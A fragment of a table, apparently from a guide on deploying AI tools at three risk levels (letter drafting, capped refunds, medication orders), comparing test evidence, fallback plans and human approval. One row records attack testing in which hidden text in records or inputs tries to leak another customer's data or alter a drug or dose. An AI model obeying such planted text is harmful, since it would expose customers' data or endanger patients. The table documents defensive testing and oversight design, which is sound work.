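| Evidence from cases | A few hundred drafts, plus planted errors | 750 clean cases for a $50 limit; 3,000 for $200 | More than 30,000 clean cases, and a trial against clinicians |
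| Evidence from attacks | Hidden text can't add another customer's data | Testers can't exceed the caps | Hidden text in a record can't change a drug or dose |
| If the tool stops | Employees write the letters | Trained employees take over, after a full-day rehearsal | Clinicians enter orders as usual |
| Decision | Draft freely; an employee sends | Act without approval, with caps and daily sampling | A clinician approves every change |
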